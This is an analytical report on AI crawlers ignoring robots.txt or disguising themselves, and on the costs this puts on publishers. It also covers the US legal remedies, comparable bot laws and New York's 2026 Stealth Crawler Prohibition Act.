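TollBit's figures suggest that AI bots bypassed robots.txt much more often during 2025. The share of their requests that did so rose from 3.3% in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reports that it was 30% by the end of 2025, and that ChatGPT-User had the highest rate, at 42%.

The widely quoted figure for the first half of 2026 is 15%. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* describes it as the share of identified AI page fetchers that reached disallowed addresses on European sites. Because the figure covers only Europe and only bots that fetch pages for users, it doesn't show that AI bots obeyed robots.txt more after 2025.

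TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised. According to Search Engine Journal, almost half of the European sites that disallowed ChatGPT-User by name still received its requests for disallowed pages, and the proportion was similar for Bytespider and Youbot. PPC Land (2026) adds that a bot can bypass a rule only on sites that have set one. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, for example, so a low number of bypasses by a newer bot may show only that few sites disallow it.

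Academic studies report more favourable results for the largest AI companies. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), which analysed a large collection of robots.txt files, cites earlier research in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the rules as written. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), which compares the files of reputable and misinformation sites, cites two more studies. One found that major AI crawlers generally followed robots.txt. The other found moderate compliance and attributed some violations to spoofing, in which an impostor uses another bot's name.

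These results are compatible with TollBit's, because the academic studies date from before December 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its assurance about ChatGPT-User, one of TollBit's worst cases. Spoofing could inflate TollBit's numbers, because a count based on declared names attributes an impostor's requests to OpenAI. But a scraper that poses as Chrome can also ignore robots.txt without being counted as a bypass.

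### Costs to websites

Bots can account for a larger share of a site's server load than of its traffic. Companies such as Fastly keep copies of popular pages on servers near readers, and delivering these copies takes little work. If a visitor requests a page with no stored copy, the request goes to the site's own server (the "origin"), which has to do more work. Readers tend to want the same recent stories, but crawlers also request old ones. Fastly found that bots made 47% of requests for stored copies and 60% of requests that reached the origin.

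The BBC serves bots between 10 million and 100 million pages a day, and Needham and Craig report that some bots overwhelm its smaller servers. Libraries and museums have had worse trouble. The GLAM-E Lab, which studies the online collections of cultural institutions, surveyed them after hearing of several such cases. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* reports that 39 of the 43 respondents had seen a recent increase in traffic, and that 27 of those 39 blamed bots collecting AI training data. Many respondents noticed the increase only when it overwhelmed their service.

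The survey shows that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't show what proportion of institutions have it. GLAM-E Lab sent its short questionnaire to mailing lists, where people who had suffered an outage were probably more likely to reply. Few respondents had been tracking bots beforehand, so many may have been guessing whose bots were responsible. Daly and Noble (2026) oppose the publishers' bill in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, but they agree that aggressive crawling can slow sites or take them offline, and that this is becoming more common.

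The financial figures are much less certain. According to the published justification for New York's bill, publishers must spend "millions of dollars" on bandwidth and security, but the passage Tobitt quotes includes no measurement. The News Media Association's estimate of a black market in copied content worth over $1 billion seems to come from a media consultant, Matthew Scott Goldstein, who was citing a company called Mordor. According to Tobitt, Goldstein's figure covered third-party scrapers and brokers together, which is not the same as a black market in news.

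### What blocking does to readership

A publisher that blocks AI bots may save on bandwidth but lose readers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied this using data on 30 newspapers and, for some of the analysis, other large news sites. About 75% of the top publishers used robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers, starting at different times from mid-2023, so the researchers could compare traffic changes at newspapers that had just blocked the crawlers with those at newspapers that had not yet done so or never did.

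Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking, relative to the other newspapers. Some of the drop could have been bots disappearing from the traffic estimates, so Zhao and Berman also used a panel that records the browsing of American households. The panel showed a similar fall, but the estimate was imprecise, so the evidence that blocking drove away human readers is weaker than the evidence that total traffic fell.

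The researchers suggest that chatbots mentioned the newspapers less often after the block, so fewer people thought of visiting them. Six weeks seems a very short time for this to happen. Chatbots sent publishers few visitors at the time, and blocking a training crawler doesn't affect a model already trained on the newspaper's articles. Publishers also chose when to block, and some may have blocked crawlers because they expected their traffic to fall.

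The main analysis stops before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews. AI products now answer many more questions about the news than they did then, so blocking could hurt publishers more or help them more. The study also counts a refusal in robots.txt as a block, so it can't show what would happen to a publisher that also managed to keep out disguised scrapers.

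## What existing law offered against disguised scrapers

A publisher whose technical defences fail can bring several claims against scrapers under American law, but no federal statute specifically forbids a scraper to pose as a reader. The publisher has to show something besides the disguise, such as copying, a broken contract or damage to its servers. In *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), published by her office, Lee, the House bill's lead sponsor, complained that website operators are "too often left in the dark about who is accessing their systems". Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance added that technical tools were not enough against foreign operators who can hide their identity.

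### Copyright and fair use

To win a copyright infringement case, a publisher has to prove that it owns the copyright in an article and that the defendant copied it. An American publisher must also register the article with the Copyright Office before suing. If it registered in time, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that the defendant wilfully infringed. The defendant may argue that the copying was fair use, which depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

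American courts have not settled whether training an AI model is fair use. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises two California rulings. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge found that training was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not, and the case then settled. In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge thought training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had argued their case poorly.

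On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to decide the question, and it upheld a judgment for Thomson Reuters against the AI company Ross Intelligence, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross had trained a competing legal research service on headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment, from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the court saw the dispute as a matter of ordinary copyright law.

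In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for a group that represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) expects the reasoning to apply to chatbots too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the headnotes should not have had copyright protection at all. The ruling binds federal courts in only three states and the Virgin Islands. Ross's product also competed directly with Westlaw and did not generate text, so a court could fairly easily distinguish it from ChatGPT.

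Newspapers have more at stake in the suit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. All three companies asked the judge on 4 September 2026 to rule without a trial, and Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) suggests that a win for the Times could upset the AI industry's business models. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million ChatGPT logs, while the publishers counted the articles OpenAI had copied and put the total at 10.8 million.

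The federal government also filed a brief, warning against constraining AI "under a misunderstanding of fair use doctrine" (United States, 2026). The last briefs were due on 6 November, according to *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

A victory for the Times would strengthen publishers in licensing talks, but it would do little to stop scrapers from disguising themselves. Infringement depends on what the defendant copied and how it used the copy, so a scraper that identified itself would be just as liable as one that posed as Chrome.

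### Breach of a site's terms

Most news sites have terms of use, and many forbid scraping. To enforce them, a publisher has to prove that a contract existed, that the publisher met its own obligations, that the scraper broke the terms and that the breach caused damage. Proving that a contract existed is difficult because a bot that fetches a public page does not usually click "I agree". Courts may still enforce posted terms against a visitor who knew about them.

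The social media company X relied on this rule when it sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools. Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California held in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024) that Bright Data had agreed to X's terms by continuing to scrape after it knew of them. But he dismissed the claim, partly because X had not shown that access to its servers caused any damage. An unidentified scraper can more easily deny knowing the terms, since the publisher doesn't know where to send a warning letter.

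Some sites' terms require bots to identify themselves. Amazon's terms require this of AI agents, for example in the user-agent string, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Unlike a statute, which would bind everyone, such terms bind only visitors who have agreed to them.

### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. A company that sues under it generally has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Congress wrote the law with hackers in mind, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to web pages that anyone can read.

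The leading case is hiQ v. LinkedIn. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs, and LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in 2022 that the Act probably does not apply to public pages, because access to them is not restricted. LinkedIn later won on its contract claim, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading, the Act does little to protect a newspaper's free articles, though it may still protect pages behind a login.

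A dispute over an undeclared AI agent reached the same court in 2026. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose assistant shops on Amazon through the user's account. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. In March, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of users' Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August.

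McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the court applied the Act to the person who accesses a computer and treated the assistant as a tool, so the user was the one accessing Amazon. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. It limited its decision to this Act, a similar California law and the facts before it, and left Amazon free to enforce its terms against its users. The decision therefore doesn't protect a company that sends its own bots to collect training data, but it removes one way of forcing agents on users' computers to identify themselves.

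### Trespass to servers

A site's owner can also sue for trespass to chattels, an old claim for interference with movable property. In 2000 eBay used it to win an injunction against Bidder's Edge, an auction-comparison site whose bot sent eBay up to 100,000 requests a day. In 2003 the California Supreme Court made such claims harder to win. Under its ruling in Intel v. Hamidi, the owner has to prove that the interference impaired the equipment or took it out of use for a substantial time.

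X's first attempt against Bright Data failed this test. Alsup pointed out that a scraper may burden a server less than a reader does, because it can fetch one file where a browser needs dozens. X added detailed allegations, and Alsup allowed the claim in a second order in November 2024 (*X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*; Alsup, 2024). X said that scrapers made up only 3% to 5% of its traffic but 99% of the requests to some parts of the site. It said this forced it to buy 10% to 20% more server capacity, at a cost of more than $100 million a year.

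Publishers could make a similar argument, because crawlers request old stories that are expensive to serve. But each publisher would have to link the burden to a particular defendant. Bright Data did not contest at this stage that it was responsible for a share of the scraping, and a newspaper can't count on the same from an operator whose requests come through thousands of home internet connections.

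### Circumventing access controls

Section 1201 of the copyright code, which Congress added in 1998, comes closest to a ban on bypassing a website's defences. It forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and not every court requires the plaintiff to defeat a fair use defence to the later copying.

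Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and other sites, argued that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt files by ignoring them. *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025) rejected this argument in December 2025. Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn, and said that a bot that disregards a request has not disabled or broken anything. He also refused to let Ziff Davis amend the claim with allegations about how the industry treats robots.txt.

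*Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the decision concerns only section 1201. A refusal in robots.txt might still help show that a scraper knew it was unwelcome, which matters for contract and trespass claims.

Section 1201 may apply when a scraper evades a barrier that tries to detect bots. Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity, alleging that SerpApi evaded Google's SearchGuard system and used proxies and false user-agent strings to copy Reddit posts from Google's results. It also alleged that Perplexity used SerpApi's service to answer questions. In the summer of 2026, a federal court in New York let most of the section 1201 claims proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

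The defendants argued that SearchGuard could not control access to text that any person could read. The court disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house for residents but not for others. It also held that Perplexity could be liable for using the tool, and SerpApi for supplying it. The ruling decides only that Reddit's allegations, if true, would support a claim. But by the same reasoning, a bot that returned disguised as Chrome after being blocked, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity's bot of doing in 2025, might well be circumventing an access control.

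Google has done worse with its own suit against SerpApi. In December 2025 it filed two claims under section 1201 of the DMCA, described in PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, and a California judge dismissed them in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, she ruled that section 1201 does not cover blocking scrapers from public search results when those results contain no copyrighted material.

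Google amended its complaint to focus on images and other content it licenses. SerpApi (2026) replied that Google had not plausibly shown that any copyright owner had authorised it to use SearchGuard to protect the owner's work. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge dismissed the amended complaint in November. The judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful, and she gave Google until 30 November to try again. Reddit had avoided the authorisation problem by describing the terms of its agreement with Google in more detail.

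A newspaper that puts a bot test in front of its own articles should have a simpler case than either company, because it owns the copyright and chose the barrier. Section 1201 may therefore already cover some of the conduct that publishers want Congress to forbid. But it does not help a publisher that relies only on robots.txt, and it does not require bots to identify themselves.

### When copyright law displaces state law

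Contract, trespass and unfair competition are matters of state law, and federal copyright law displaces state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. A state claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Ziff Davis lost its unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI because copyright law displaced it. Reddit lost its unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims on the same ground, and the court did not accept that evading SearchGuard was a sufficient extra element.

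Alsup went further in X Corp. v. Bright Data. He held that copyright law can displace a state claim that has an extra element if enforcing the claim would undermine what Congress intended. X did not own its users' posts, but its terms would have let it stop others from copying them. Alsup thought this interfered with users' right to decide who copies their posts, other people's right to fair use and everyone's freedom to copy facts. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) warned that if other courts followed the decision, it would be harder to use contracts and state law to stop scraping.

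Publishers are in a better position than X because they usually own what they publish, but Alsup's points about fair use and facts would still apply to them. A state law that banned scraping, or charged AI companies for copying articles, would look much like a state copyright law and would be at serious risk of being preempted by federal copyright law.

A state law that only required bots to identify themselves ought to be safer from preemption by federal copyright law. A bot could break such a law while copying only facts, or obey it while infringing copyright, so the duty is separate from copyright. Alsup's second order gives this view some support. He let X argue that Bright Data had committed fraudulent business practices by disguising its access, although he refused to revive most of the claims about copying. The Reddit ruling is less encouraging, because that court treated evasion as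 a detail of a dispute about copying. New York's bill would probably face the same objection, but a federal law would not, because Congress can add to its own copyright statute.

### Finding someone to sue

All these claims need a defendant. A publisher can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court to order an internet provider to name the customer behind an IP address. If the scraper used a residential proxy, the order will identify only a household. The publisher then has to pursue the proxy company, which may be abroad and may not have kept records.

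Even a large company that knows whom to sue can struggle to prove how its data was taken. At a hearing in X's case against Bright Data, Judge Alsup asked whether X's lawyers could say that Bright Data was intruding on X's systems. They could not, and knew only that Bright Data was selling data that it must have got from X.

The scrapers that companies have sued were mostly easy to find. Bright Data and SerpApi advertise their services, and Perplexity's answers showed users where the text came from. According to its complaint, Reddit also set a trap by publishing a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and the contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. Such a trap works for a product that quotes recent pages, but would rarely expose a company that collected the text for training. Suing a known scraper also has risks. Bright Data filed antitrust claims against X in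 return, and Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025) reports that Judge Alsup let most of them proceed.

Under a disclosure law, a publisher would not have to prove copying or damage, but an operator that broke the law would be just as hard to find. Three earlier laws against disguised or automated software give some idea of how much such a law can achieve.

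### The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003

The CAN-SPAM Act is the closest precedent for requiring scrapers to identify themselves. It forbids false or misleading information about who sent a commercial email. An email's "From" line is as easy to falsify as a bot's user-agent string. The Act also requires senders to include a postal address and a working way to unsubscribe, but they don't need the recipient's consent. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under the Act, but ordinary recipients cannot.

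The FTC brought about 20 cases in the first two years of the CAN-SPAM Act. Its largest penalty under the Act, $2.95 million, came in 2024 from Verkada, a security-camera company that had sent marketing emails under its own name but without a proper way to unsubscribe. Internet companies won much larger judgments against spammers but often couldn't collect them. In 2008, Facebook won an $873 million judgment against a Canadian who later declared bankruptcy.

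Established companies mostly complied. When FTC staff tested large online retailers in 2005, about nine in ten honoured requests to unsubscribe. But spam kept growing. The filtering company MessageLabs classed about 89% of email as spam in 2010, though by other companies' counts the share has since fallen considerably.

Technology has probably done more than the Act to protect inboxes. In 2004 the FTC advised Congress against a national do-not-email list because spammers would ignore it as long as nobody could verify where a message came from. Email companies then adopted signatures that tie a message to a domain, much as Web Bot Auth does for a bot's request. Google and Yahoo have required these signatures from bulk senders since 2024.

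The comparison with spam works well for the law but less well for the technology. A mail provider can reject unsigned bulk email because honest senders can all sign it, but a newspaper that rejected unsigned visitors would shut out its readers. Spam also has to lead the recipient to a seller or a payment page, which investigators can trace, while a scraper only has to copy the text.

### The BOTS Act of 2016

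The Better Online Ticket Sales Act bans bypassing the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, and knowingly selling tickets bought that way. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce it. The act resembles section 1201 more than a disclosure law, since using a bot that identified itself would still be illegal if the bot evaded a limit. But scrapers also use the methods it targets, such as false accounts and hidden IP addresses.

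The FTC brought no cases for more than four years. In January 2021 it announced its first three, against ticket brokers in New York. The penalties came to $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only about $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. Enforcement then stopped until 2025, when President Trump ordered the FTC to pursue ticket bots more rigorously. That August the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, accusing it of using thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy more than 379,000 tickets in about a year. In September it sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, accusing them of knowingly letting brokers exceed the limits.

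That made five federal cases in nine years, against an industry whose customers complain loudly and often. Ticket brokers should also be easier to catch than scrapers, because they need accounts and payment cards and have to offer the tickets for sale. If the FTC enforced a scraping law at the same rate, most operators would be unlikely to face a case, though a few large penalties might still deter AI companies with reputations to protect. The enforcement record may also explain why some publishers would prefer a private right of action, which lets the injured party sue without waiting for the government.

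### California's bot law

California's law, in force since July 2019, is the only one of the three that directly addresses bots that pose as people. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The operator must also intend to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator that clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

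The state's attorney general does not appear to have announced any cases under the law in its first six years. The law may have led companies to start labeling their bots, but nobody seems to have measured this. It does not itself give private parties a right to sue, and it requires proof of intent on two points, which makes a case hard to prove.

The California law is the weakest of the three comparisons as a guide to scraping. It protects people from being deceived in conversation, while a disguised scraper hides its identity from a server and may never communicate with a person. The law's wording is still a useful warning, because the House bill's ban on stealth bots also covers those that "intentionally misrepresent their identity", and intent is difficult to prove even when the operator is known.

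## New York's stealth crawler bill and other American drafts, 2026

The first American proposal of 2026 went beyond disclosure and would have made AI companies pay publishers. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association of more than 700 media companies, brands, agencies and advertising technology firms, released it as a draft federal law on 2 February. IAB (2026) argued that publishers could not wait for the Supreme Court to settle the copyright cases, because few advertising-funded sites would be left by then.

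### A claim to payment

IAB's draft *AI Accountability for Publishers Act* (2026) relies on unjust enrichment, an old legal principle that someone who benefits at another's expense should not keep the benefit without paying for it. A publisher could sue anyone who used a bot to exploit its copyrighted content without consent, if this led to the training or operation of a generative AI system, an AI-written summary, or a breach of the site's terms. A company that hired someone else's bot would also be liable. The publisher could recover the value of the content or its own lost profits, whichever was greater, plus any profits the defendant made from the content. Lost profits could include income lost when readers stopped visiting the site.

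In Digiday's *WTF is the IAB's AI Accountability for Publishers Act*, the IAB's general counsel, Michael Hahn, explains that this approach is attractive because unjust enrichment has no fair use defence. But copyright law can displace such claims, and Ziff Davis lost its unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI for this reason. Congress could solve this, and the draft would override the section of the copyright code on fair use. MediaPost's *IAB Unveils Draft Bill Aimed At AI Scraping* questioned why that section would apply to unjust enrichment at all. Hahn replied that the draft would prevail wherever it conflicted with copyright law.

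AI companies would therefore lose their main courtroom defence for content that bots had collected. Paul Ragusa of the law firm Baker Botts told Digiday to expect resistance from both the Trump administration and the technology industry.

In the IAB's draft, disclosure mainly affects the damages a court awards. Damages triple if the operator, even through carelessness, ignores robots.txt or fails to disclose its bot's identity and purpose accurately. They also triple if the operator "conflates" a search bot with a scraping bot, a provision Digiday took to be aimed at Google.

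A claim to payment and a duty of disclosure can lead to opposite results. If an AI company uses a bot that identifies itself to fetch a newspaper article, then trains a model on the article without a licence, the company would owe money under the IAB's draft but would not have violated a disclosure law. If a disguised bot fetched the same article only to check that a link worked, the IAB's draft would probably not apply, but the bot's operator would have violated a disclosure law. A publisher claiming payment also has to prove what happened to its article on someone else's computers, whereas a false user-agent string is already in the publisher's log.

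The IAB planned to find a sponsor in Congress, according to Axios' *Ad lobby seeks law to protect publishers from AI scraping* (2026), but it does not appear to have found one. State legislators could not easily have taken up the idea instead, because federal copyright law might well override a state law that required payment for copying. The bills that made progress required only disclosure.

### The other states

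When the House bill appeared in July, the News/Media Alliance described it as an attempt to nationalise a collection of state bills. The Alliance said legislators had proposed "AI transparency legislation" in Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas and Utah, but gave no bill numbers. WNA's *Support the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), an appeal to newspaper publishers, then said these states and New York had "their own transparency laws". None of the six states appears to have had a law in force requiring scrapers to identify themselves.

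Some of the bills may not have been about scraping. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* (2026) reports that the year's AI transparency bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah dealt with frontier models, the largest and most powerful AI systems. Tennessee's bill passed the state House and reached the Senate on 20 April, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The legislation tracker Ungovr says a sweeping AI effort in Tennessee gave way to a study due in January 2027. Nebraska enacted an AI law in April, but it covers farm data and chatbot safety, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026).

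Missouri's broader AI bills all died when the legislature adjourned. Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the Trump administration and to fears that state rules could cost Missouri nearly $900 million in federal broadband money. The Texas legislature holds no regular session in even-numbered years, and there is no sign that Texas or Utah enacted a rule on scrapers.

### Who and what New York's bill covers

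The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), a bill about scraping, passed both houses of the legislature. Senator Michael Gianaris, the Senate's deputy majority leader, introduced it on 16 April, and the Senate later amended it. The amended text is just over two pages long.

The draft defines a crawler as software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes or otherwise accesses a website". Its examples include AI agents, but also "client" and "user agent", technical terms that cover ordinary browsers. Read literally, the definition makes a subscriber's copy of Chrome a crawler. A court would probably avoid that result, but the text does not distinguish software that works through thousands of pages by itself from software that opens one page for a person.

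The bill protects any "covered news source". To qualify, a source has to inform the public in the way that newspapers and broadcasters traditionally do, and spend substantial labour, skill and money on its content. It also has to publish or update at least monthly, have a process for correcting errors, and have at least 1,000 monthly users, viewers, listeners or subscribers in New York. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) point out in *Web Scraping Digest*, a law firm's analysis, that the source need not be based in the state, so a newspaper in Manchester could qualify.

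A company that crawls millions of sites cannot check whether each one has a corrections policy and an audience of a thousand New Yorkers. The cheapest way to comply might be for its bots to identify themselves everywhere, which would extend the bill's effect well beyond news sites.

### What a crawler would have to disclose

A crawler would have to disclose its identity and purpose before or at the time of its visit. Its user-agent string would have to name the software, the version and the company behind the software, as in "ExampleBot/0.1 (Example AI Inc.)". The crawler would also have to disclose its "specific nature and purpose", including every possible use of the content, in a format the publisher can access.

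PPC Land (2026) notes that the bill sets no technical standard for this second disclosure. Martinez and colleagues doubt that a user-agent string could hold all the necessary detail. But the bill seems to require only the identity in the string, so an operator could perhaps describe the purpose in another header or on a web page linked from the string.

The bigger problem is that companies would have to disclose everything the content "could be used for". Common Crawl, for example, gives its archive to anyone and can't foresee how they will use it. A cautious company could comply by listing every use it can imagine, but the publisher would learn very little. Publishers would learn more about mixed-use crawlers. Google would have to state that Googlebot's copies may go into AI-written answers as well as search results, though it could keep using one crawler for both.

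The identity rule also has a gap, because the string has to name the company behind the software, which may not be the company using it. If an AI company rented a cloud browser, the string might name only the firm that made the browser. The bill's general duty to disclose the crawler's "identity" might still cover the AI company, but this isn't explicit in the text.

### Harm, fines and subpoenas

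New York's bill prohibits an operator from deploying a stealth crawler in a way that "would damage, impair or burden" a news source's operation or otherwise cause economic harm, so hiding a crawler's identity is not a violation by itself. This test is probably easier to meet than California's test for trespass, which requires an owner to prove that the interference impaired its equipment. A publisher's hosting costs might be enough to show a burden under New York's bill, though a single disguised visit with no noticeable cost might not be.

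Only the state's attorney general could sue. A court could order the operator to stop and impose a civil penalty of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Martinez and colleagues find it unclear what counts as one violation. The operator of a disguised crawler that visited 100 newspapers daily for 30 days could owe up to $450,000 if a court treated this as a single violation, or up to $45 million if it counted each newspaper separately.

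Under the bill, the attorney general also need not prove that "any person has been injured", which fits awkwardly with a prohibition that depends on harm. This probably means that the state would have to show that the crawling was of a harmful kind, but not identify a particular victim and its losses.

The bill would give publishers a way to find out who is scraping them. A publisher could ask a court clerk for a subpoena before any lawsuit, and the clerk would have to issue it. The subpoena would order a "service provider", such as an internet company, to identify the alleged violator and preserve any evidence. Martinez and colleagues observe that the bill doesn't seem to restrict what the publisher does with the name. The publisher could send a warning letter or sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract.

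This may be the most useful part of the bill for publishers, who often can't pursue their existing claims because they don't know whom to sue. But a provider would have to hand over only the information it has, so scrapers that use residential proxies would still be hard to trace.

### What the May amendment changed

The April version was a different kind of law, because the New York State Senate's original text let publishers sue for themselves. The main changes were these:

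| | April version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations protected | Print and digital publications | Also television, radio, cable and satellite |
| Time of disclosure | Before access | Before access or at the same time |
| Who could be liable | Any person, including a government body | Individuals, businesses and associations, with their affiliates and owners |
| Who could sue | The publisher | Only the attorney general |
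| Money at stake | The publisher's loss or $10,000 per violation, whichever was greater, plus legal fees | Civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day per violation |

Publishers lost the most from the change. Under the April version, a newspaper that could prove its case against a scraper could have collected at least $10,000 per violation without persuading an official to act. Under the amended version, it would depend on the attorney general to act, and any penalty would go to the state. The government brought few cases under the federal laws on spam and ticket bots, which suggests that this difference could matter a great deal.

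The change in timing helps operators. A bot can easily name itself when it requests a page, but it is harder to see how it could give notice before that request to a site it had never visited.

The amendment also moved the disclosure rules out of the definition of a stealth crawler and into their own section, under which a crawler "shall disclose" its identity and purpose. The attorney general could argue that this creates a separate duty, so that an undeclared crawler breaks the law even if it does no harm. An operator would answer that the bill uses the word "violation" only for deploying a stealth crawler harmfully. The operator's argument seems stronger, but the wording is open to dispute.

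### Passage and lobbying

The New York State Assembly's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), a matching bill introduced on 8 May at the request of Assemblymember Steven Otis, already had the new wording. According to PPC Land, the Senate's technology committee approved the amended bill by 6 votes to 1 on 21 May, and the full Senate passed it by 60 to 1 on 2 June. The Assembly passed it on 5 June.

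FeedBagel's *New York Senate Passes First-of-its-Kind Bill Requiring Bot Transparency for News Sites* reproduces a statement that the News/Media Alliance and the New York News Publishers Association led the effort to draft and promote the bill. The state's broadcasters also supported the bill, which the amendment had extended to protect them.

Some of the bill's supporters overstated what they had won. In News/Media Alliance's *First in the Nation Legislation*, Diane Kennedy of the publishers' association praises a "meaningful private right of action", though the amendment had removed it. David Donovan of the broadcasters' association says that the bill bans stealth crawlers from extracting news "without permission or payment". The bill would require neither of a crawler that properly identified itself. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That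 Scrape News Sites* overstates the bill even more, although the article explains that the governor had not yet approved it.

The technology trade association NetChoice asked the Assembly's leaders on 4 June not to advance the bill. NetChoice (2026) objected that the definition of a crawler would cover search engines, security scanners, archives and tools that generate link previews. It also objected that an operator could be liable without knowing that a site was a covered news source, and that publishers could obtain subpoenas without evidence. The subpoena objection is strong, because the bill does not require a publisher to show the clerk anything. The objection about knowledge is weaker, because an operator whose bots always identified themselves would have less reason to care which sites were covered. NetChoice also pointed out that the bill doesn't settle who is responsible when an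 AI agent acts for a customer.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and other civil society groups wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul asking her to veto the bill. *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject* (Alajaji and Noble, 2026) announced the letter on 3 August. The groups feared that the bill would expose people with good reasons to crawl anonymously. The letter cites The Markup, a news site whose crawlers posed as Firefox browsers to learn whether Amazon favoured its own products in search results.

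Privacy Badger, the EFF's own tool, is a better example for New York than The Markup's investigation, to which the bill would not have applied because Amazon's shop is not a news source. Privacy Badger crawls sites anonymously to find software that tracks visitors, and news sites often carry such software. A publisher might argue that exposing its trackers caused it economic harm.

### The governor's decision

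A New York bill can wait months for the governor's decision. Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, reported that the legislature had passed more than 750 bills in its session. The governor calls them up in batches over the rest of the year. The session usually stays open, technically, until the end of December. If a bill formally reaches her during the session, she has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it before it becomes law without her signature.

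The governor's third option is to negotiate "chapter amendments", in which she agrees to approve a bill now and lawmakers agree to pass changes to it the following year (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). In December 2025 Hochul signed the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI models, after legislators agreed to reduce its penalties and bring it closer to California's law. A similar deal on the crawler bill could amend the text that the legislature passed in June by narrowing the list of uses to disclose or adding a check on subpoenas.

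PPC Land reported in June that the legislature delivered the bill to the governor as soon as it passed. That is hard to reconcile with the ten-day limit, since Martinez and colleagues described the bill as still awaiting her signature on 13 October. By 23 November, Hochul had signed 40 bills and vetoed 21 in one batch, with chapter amendments for at least five.

There seem to be no later reports of Hochul signing or vetoing the crawler bill, so it was probably still awaiting her decision in early December. She may, however, have acted on it in the November batch without attracting notice. If she signed it on 31 December, it would take effect 90 days later, on 31 March 2027.

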